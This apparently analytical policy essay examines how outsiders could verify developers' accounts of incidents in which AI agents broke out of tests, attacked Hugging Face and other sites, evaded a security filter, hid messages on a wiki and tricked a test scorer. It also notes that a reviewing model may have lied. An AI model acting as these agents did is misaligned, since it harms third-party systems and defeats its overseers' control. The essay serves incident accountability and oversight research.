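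Not all of these consequences are evidence of motive. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed to repair their test systems whatever they told the public, because otherwise the models might have broken out again. The subpoena and the attorneys general's letter are better evidence, because they resulted from the public learning whose model it was. Even so, a company could have hoped for good publicity and misjudged how officials would react.

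OpenAI would have had reason to confess even if it gained nothing from the publicity. In the earlier invented example, an admission does the company 100 units of harm, blaming a state does 40 if people believe it, and an exposed lie does 190, which is the harm of the admission plus a penalty of 90. If the chance of exposure was 90%, given what Hugging Face knew, lying would do 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 190 = 175 units of harm on average, compared with 100 for the truth. The wish to look advanced can help explain the tone of OpenAI's statement, but it isn't needed to explain why OpenAI named its own models.

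### A false story would have been hard to tell

These cases are a poor test of whether developers would blame a state, because a company that told the truth may have done so only because a lie would probably have been exposed. Hugging Face had its logs of the attack, the name of OpenAI's server and the account where the agents had stored their files. Other companies, including the maker of Artifactory and the service that hosted the storage account, had more of the evidence. Teams from across OpenAI also worked on the response. If 200 employees knew the truth and each independently had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would talk was about 98%.

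Anthropic deserves more credit on this point because no victim had come forward and it published within a week of finding the incidents. It could have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI, but silence was still risky because Irregular knew about the tests, and reporters and politicians were looking for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Staying silent became harder still for Meta once Anthropic had described the faulty set-up, since people could ask which other developers had used the same testing firm.

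Blaming a state would also have been awkward. Nobody had accused one, so a developer would have had to raise the idea itself and supply evidence for it. The break-ins all began in tests, where no foreign customer had an account to misuse, so OpenAI would have had to claim that spies had stolen its unreleased model or hijacked its agents inside its own network. Customers might find either claim nearly as worrying as the truth. With a loss of 90 from a theft story, as in the earlier example, lying would benefit the developer only if the chance of exposure were below 10%.

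A developer could blame a foreign state much more easily if its agent had been working for an ordinary customer. The customer might have registered abroad, the victim might have few logs, and the developer could point to a real account. The medicines distributor is in that position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's conduct after their own tests went wrong is weak evidence of what they would do in such a case.

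Outsiders also cannot tell how many cases the developers kept to themselves. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside the limits set for them, and Anthropic did not answer that question. Suppose models act alone in ten break-ins, and developers admit to four, say nothing about four and falsely blame a state for two. The public would see four admissions and two apparent state attacks. A study of how developers describe their own models' break-ins would then find only honest accounts, because the two false ones would be counted as state attacks.

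## Outside checks on a developer's account

Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, but the medicines distributor has no such clue, so somebody else would have to detect a false account. How well an outsider can detect one depends on whether it sees the raw records (the prompts, reasoning and logs), who decides what it may investigate, and whether the developer can stop it from publishing. A check can deter a false account by raising either q, the chance of exposure, or P, the penalty for lying. Most existing checks raise one and barely affect the other.

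### Six days inside OpenAI

The best-documented outside review so far is by Wijk and colleagues. Two of the three reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 and were not paid, though they used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents left for each other. The reviewers couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

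OpenAI chose the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. This left out the agents' actions during training in May and most of their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. The reviewers could therefore establish what the agents did in one week in July, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

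OpenAI could also remove anything from the review that wasn't already public. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the reviewers could say at the front whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't disclose, and they said it hadn't. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers and that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

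One of the reviewers' methods would be useful for checking an accusation against a state. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 chosen by a simpler search. The reviewers then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Someone checking the medicines case could similarly pick 100 commands at random from the distributor's logs and see whether the developer had handed over the session that produced each one.

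Even raw records can mislead. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made one command look like another while trying out ways to fool the test's scorer. The reviewers had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

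Still, the review improved the public explanation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents were seeking the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was less open in some ways. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's account included both code and evidence from its systems.

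If OpenAI had blamed a spy, these transcripts would have contradicted it, because they contained no order to attack Hugging Face. But a company planning to blame a spy would probably not have invited the reviewers, so a voluntary review is useful for testing a confession but much less likely to expose a lie. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, both to validate its findings and to assist its lawyers. American courts often let companies keep work done for their lawyers confidential, so the public may learn nothing from this kind of check.

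### Searching from outside

The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, investigated without being invited. In early September 2026 it revealed that OpenAI's agents had been passing messages on the German wiki for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had made more than 15,000 edits and that about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, was finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he gave the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to the Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Researchers found traces on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, according to Fortune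 (2026). Agents had requested a single news address there tens of thousands of times, and those requests wrote somebody's access key into a log that anyone could read.

Wiedermann-Moeller's most important discovery concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report had disclosed that on May 13 an agent used one exposed Hugging Face access token to look for a protein file. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, says he found that agents had compromised two accounts that day and used them to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in. They found no sign that the attempt had worked, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack.

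OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed the May 13 event. It had, but the published description left out the part that most resembled an attack, which OpenAI may not have known about in August. The company had also volunteered a similar episode from May 26, in which agents used six exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay for web traffic, so it wasn't hiding everything that happened in May. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have caught the omission, because May was outside the dates OpenAI had set.

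Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found further cases in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise three episodes between May 25 and June 21 in which agents on ordinary research tasks probed data providers for weaknesses. In one, a security filter blocked an agent from downloading a public file from an Australian health agency. Within minutes the agent tried to attack the site, then fetched the same file from a server the agency used for testing. Transluce tied two of the three episodes to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. It found the same pattern in records from as early as March 6, two months before the first event in OpenAI's report, although that doesn't prove the March agents were OpenAI's.

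OpenAI couldn't narrow these searches or delay publication of the findings. The searches also helped the company learn what its own models had done. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of its AI's attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective found it.

But the searchers saw no prompts, so their evidence is much better at showing whose agents were involved than why they acted. Some of it would also be easy to fake. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to pass off an attack as a malfunction could name its accounts after OpenAI and copy phrases researchers have published. The method also works only when agents leave public traces, and an agent that empties a medicines distributor's private database for a paying customer may leave none.

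OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet about the wiki activity suggests how the public record could become skewed even if no one lies. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI promptly disclosed the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but classed the wiki activity as misalignment, for which it says no clear reporting standard exists. Developers would presumably always class an attack by foreign hackers as a security incident. If they keep to this distinction, they will report foreign attacks promptly and many of their own models' lapses late or never. OpenAI has said its disclosure practices need to expand, and it told Reuters it was working on a framework for reporting misalignment.

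### Assessors who stay

An evaluator with continuing access doesn't have to rely on the developer to admit a problem. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why that matters. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to judge the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

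That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to have embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company under agreed terms. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic (October 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
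| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Power over publication | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information |
| Timing | No right to delay mentioned in its summary of the terms | It can request delays |

Anthropic's terms look stronger for checking an accusation against a state, because an assessor with an employee's access can follow a lead that nobody foresaw when signing the contract. OpenAI has four sets of assessors, and keeping all of them friendly is harder, but a false account could involve something that none of their agreed scopes covers. In a military crisis, a delay of even a few days would make the assessors useless.

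Redaction is a bigger problem for accusations than for most other findings, because customers' names, payment records and server addresses are confidential and also make up most of the evidence that a particular government was involved. An assessor could accept these redactions if it kept an absolute right to say publicly, in one sentence, whether the evidence supports the accusation.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Most assessors study models, and it is unclear whether those at either company may also see the files of the staff who track hackers and make the accusations.

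Even a small added chance of exposure can matter. In the first invented example, the 20 employees who might talk created a 33% chance of exposure, short of the 40% needed to deter a lie. An assessor with an independent 11% chance of finding and reporting the lie would raise the total to just over 40%. Carelessness is much harder to deter, because that required an 89% chance of exposure and employees can't reveal a mistake they haven't noticed.

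Someone would have to review every serious incident routinely to catch careless accounts. METR has proposed something close to this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

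### Officials with legal powers

Intelligence agencies can sometimes confirm an accusation quickly from intercepted messages, but outsiders may wait years to check it. After hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within four weeks, but some security specialists remained unconvinced because the bureau had published so little evidence. American prosecutors did not release a detailed account until September 2018. An agency may also know that a foreign service was interested in the medicines distributor without knowing what anyone typed into the model.

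The Cyber Safety Review Board was better placed to question a company, and its questions led Microsoft to correct a false explanation. But it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and it no longer operates. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

A successor to the Board for AI incidents would need the powers that the Board lacked. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials can't know in advance every detail they will want, so they need the power to investigate after a serious incident. Officials would want to know, for example, whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. In OpenAI's case, a volunteer in Bielefeld provided part of that information two months later. Arnold and Llerena also point out that when reporting is voluntary, a company that offers information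 attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. These audits can help check whether a company keeps its logs and follows its own procedures, but they could come many months after a disputed accusation. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. Under such restrictions, an auditor's finding that a developer had blamed the wrong country might not reach the officials deciding how to respond to that country.

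The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. These fines cover misleading information given to the Commission, but not lies in a press release.

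The EU's AI Act mostly excludes research and testing on models that a company hasn't yet put on the market. A developer might invoke this exclusion after an incident like OpenAI's, which mainly involved an unreleased research model. The Commission would find it easier to investigate a break-in by a model on sale to customers, as in the medicines case.

### Employees and shareholders

Employees are often the only people who know that a developer's account is false. California's SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. An engineer who knew that the developer had lied about one stolen database might not be protected.

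An employee of a listed company can also report suspected securities fraud to the SEC. Federal law protects employees who do this, and the SEC pays informants 10 to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. If such rewards raised each employee's chance of talking from 2% to 3%, the chance that at least one of the 20 would talk would rise from 33% to 46%, enough to make the lie in the first example unprofitable.

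Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026, so many more investors could now sue if it gave a false account of what its models did. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they would have to show that the statement mattered to the share price and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. Shareholders' losses could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. If exposing a lie cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, they would lose $20 billion, although normally only those who bought while the lie was believed could recover anything.

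The rule does less to discourage inquiries that end too soon, because carelessness isn't fraud unless it amounts to recklessness. But a company that sells new shares is liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents even if it made an honest mistake. A developer about to sell shares therefore has a good reason to finish its inquiry before it describes an incident in those documents.

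Shareholder lawsuits are a weak way to discover a lie. Since 1995, federal law has generally stopped shareholders from demanding a company's records until a judge allows their complaint to proceed, so they need to know a good deal about the logs before they can see them. The threat of a lawsuit therefore raises P a lot and q only slightly.

Listed companies must also report material cybersecurity incidents to the SEC within four business days of deciding that they are material. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it might not cover a model that used the developer's servers to rob a medicines distributor. Even when the rule applies, the company doesn't have to say who was responsible.

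### When the developer's government wants the same culprit

The hardest case is one in which the developer's own government would also benefit from the accusation. Suppose an American developer says that Chinese hackers directed the break-in at the distributor while officials in Washington are trying to win support for tighter export controls. Even honest officials might ask fewer questions about a conclusion they find useful.

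An official confirmation is much weaker evidence if the government would also confirm most false accusations, which is quite possible if its agencies rely on records that the developer chose to send them. For example, if an accusation starts with a 75% chance of being true, and the government would confirm 90% of true accusations and 30% of false ones, its confirmation raises the probability to 90%. If it would confirm 80% of false ones, the probability rises only to about 77%.

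American intelligence has mistakenly blamed a foreign state for an attack before. The US government said that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on the night of August 4, 1964, and Congress authorised the use of force three days later. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack happened that night. He found that the agency had passed on intercepts that supported the claim and left out most of those that contradicted it. The agency released his study in 2005.

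Several other checks weaken when the government sides with the developer. It can classify the evidence, which would deter whistleblowers, and it can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit. A regulator that answers to the same administration may decide not to investigate. A company that doubts its own accusation might hesitate to withdraw it after ministers have repeated it.

Investigators abroad are harder to discourage. Victims in other countries have their own logs, and foreign security firms can compare technical traces with their own records. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators elsewhere that have agreed to protect it. But American allies may distrust China too, or may not want to contradict Washington in public, so their agreement with an American accusation would be more convincing if they had examined the evidence independently.

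Whether anybody sent the orders is also a separate question from who sent them. Identifying the sender's employer may take secret intelligence. Finding out whether anybody ordered the export of the database requires reading the prompts, which an embedded assessor could do without a security clearance. A government that wanted to blame China could still exaggerate the link to Beijing, but it would have trouble claiming that someone had ordered what a model did unprompted.

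### A body without governments

In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a body that would depend on no government. Their report, *Stateless Attribution*, which Microsoft funded, called for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of experts from companies and universities. It would investigate major attacks with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings. The researchers left governments out so that people in rival countries would be more willing to believe the results. Milton Mueller and colleagues at Georgia Tech took up the same problem in 2019 in *Cyber Attribution: Can a New Institution Achieve Transnational Credibility?*

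The consortium's plan for getting evidence fits ordinary hacking better than AI incidents. A hacked company usually has the most useful logs and wants to know who attacked it. When an AI agent is involved, the most useful records belong to the developer, whose account the consortium would be checking. Developers would have to agree to cooperate before an incident, because afterwards only those telling the truth would be keen to cooperate. Funding would also be difficult, since the companies most able to pay for such a body are the ones it would investigate.

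Secrecy would limit it further. Without governments, the consortium would receive few intercepted messages, so it might confirm that a person had directed the agent but be unable to tell who that person was working for. Even this modest result would rule out the false accounts that matter most here.

An international body would also be slow. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to which nearly every country belongs, set up a team in 2018 to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020, after Syria had refused to cooperate, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A finding three years after an attack can still damage a liar's reputation, but it comes too late to calm a military crisis.

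Developers could reduce the delay without giving up any secrets at first. Within a day of linking an incident to its model, a developer could send the consortium a hash of the relevant logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The logs would stay private, but investigators who saw them months later could tell whether anyone had edited them since. A hash wouldn't expose false entries that were already there, such as the ones OpenAI's agents created, or show that the developer had left records out. Random checks against the victim's logs would help find missing records.

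### The least that an accusation should come with

Each claim within an accusation against a state needs its own evidence and its own stated level of confidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Who can check it if it has to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran on the developer's model | At least one specific match between the developer's records and the victim's | The victim |
| A person ordered the harmful steps | The prompts behind the most serious steps, and a list of any steps that nobody requested | An assessor with access to the full transcripts |
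| That person worked for a particular government | Indicators of compromise, the times of activity, and any overlap with a known group | Security firms in more than one country |
| Other explanations are less likely | What the investigators did to test for autonomous action, a faulty test, a hijacked agent and ordinary criminals | An assessor who can rerun the model |
| The account is complete | What has expired, what the developer is withholding and why, and when it will next update the account | An assessor, who can compare samples from the victim's logs |

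The first row is achievable, since OpenAI and Hugging Face found several such matches within a day of comparing notes. The second row matters most for the suspicion that developers blame spies for malfunctions, and readers of Anthropic's 2025 accusation against China had to take that row almost entirely on trust.

A developer under pressure to speak in the first few hours could fill in the first row and mark the others as unknown. It could say that its model carried out the break-in and that it doesn't yet know whether anyone ordered it. If two countries were close to war, that would be much safer than a confident accusation corrected six weeks later.

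Some honest developers would fail the test because they had already deleted their logs. They should be able to say so and have an assessor confirm that the deletion followed their normal schedule. Their accusations would still deserve less confidence, which would give developers a reason to keep records longer.

The standard would have an effect even without a law if journalists, customers and officials discounted accusations that didn't meet it. In the earlier example of a careless developer, a full inquiry cost 64 on average, and an unsupported accusation cost 40 if everyone believed it. If people thought the unsupported accusation had less than a 60% chance of being true, and reacted in proportion, it would cost more than 64. The developer would then do better to finish the inquiry, even if nobody could have exposed the mistake.
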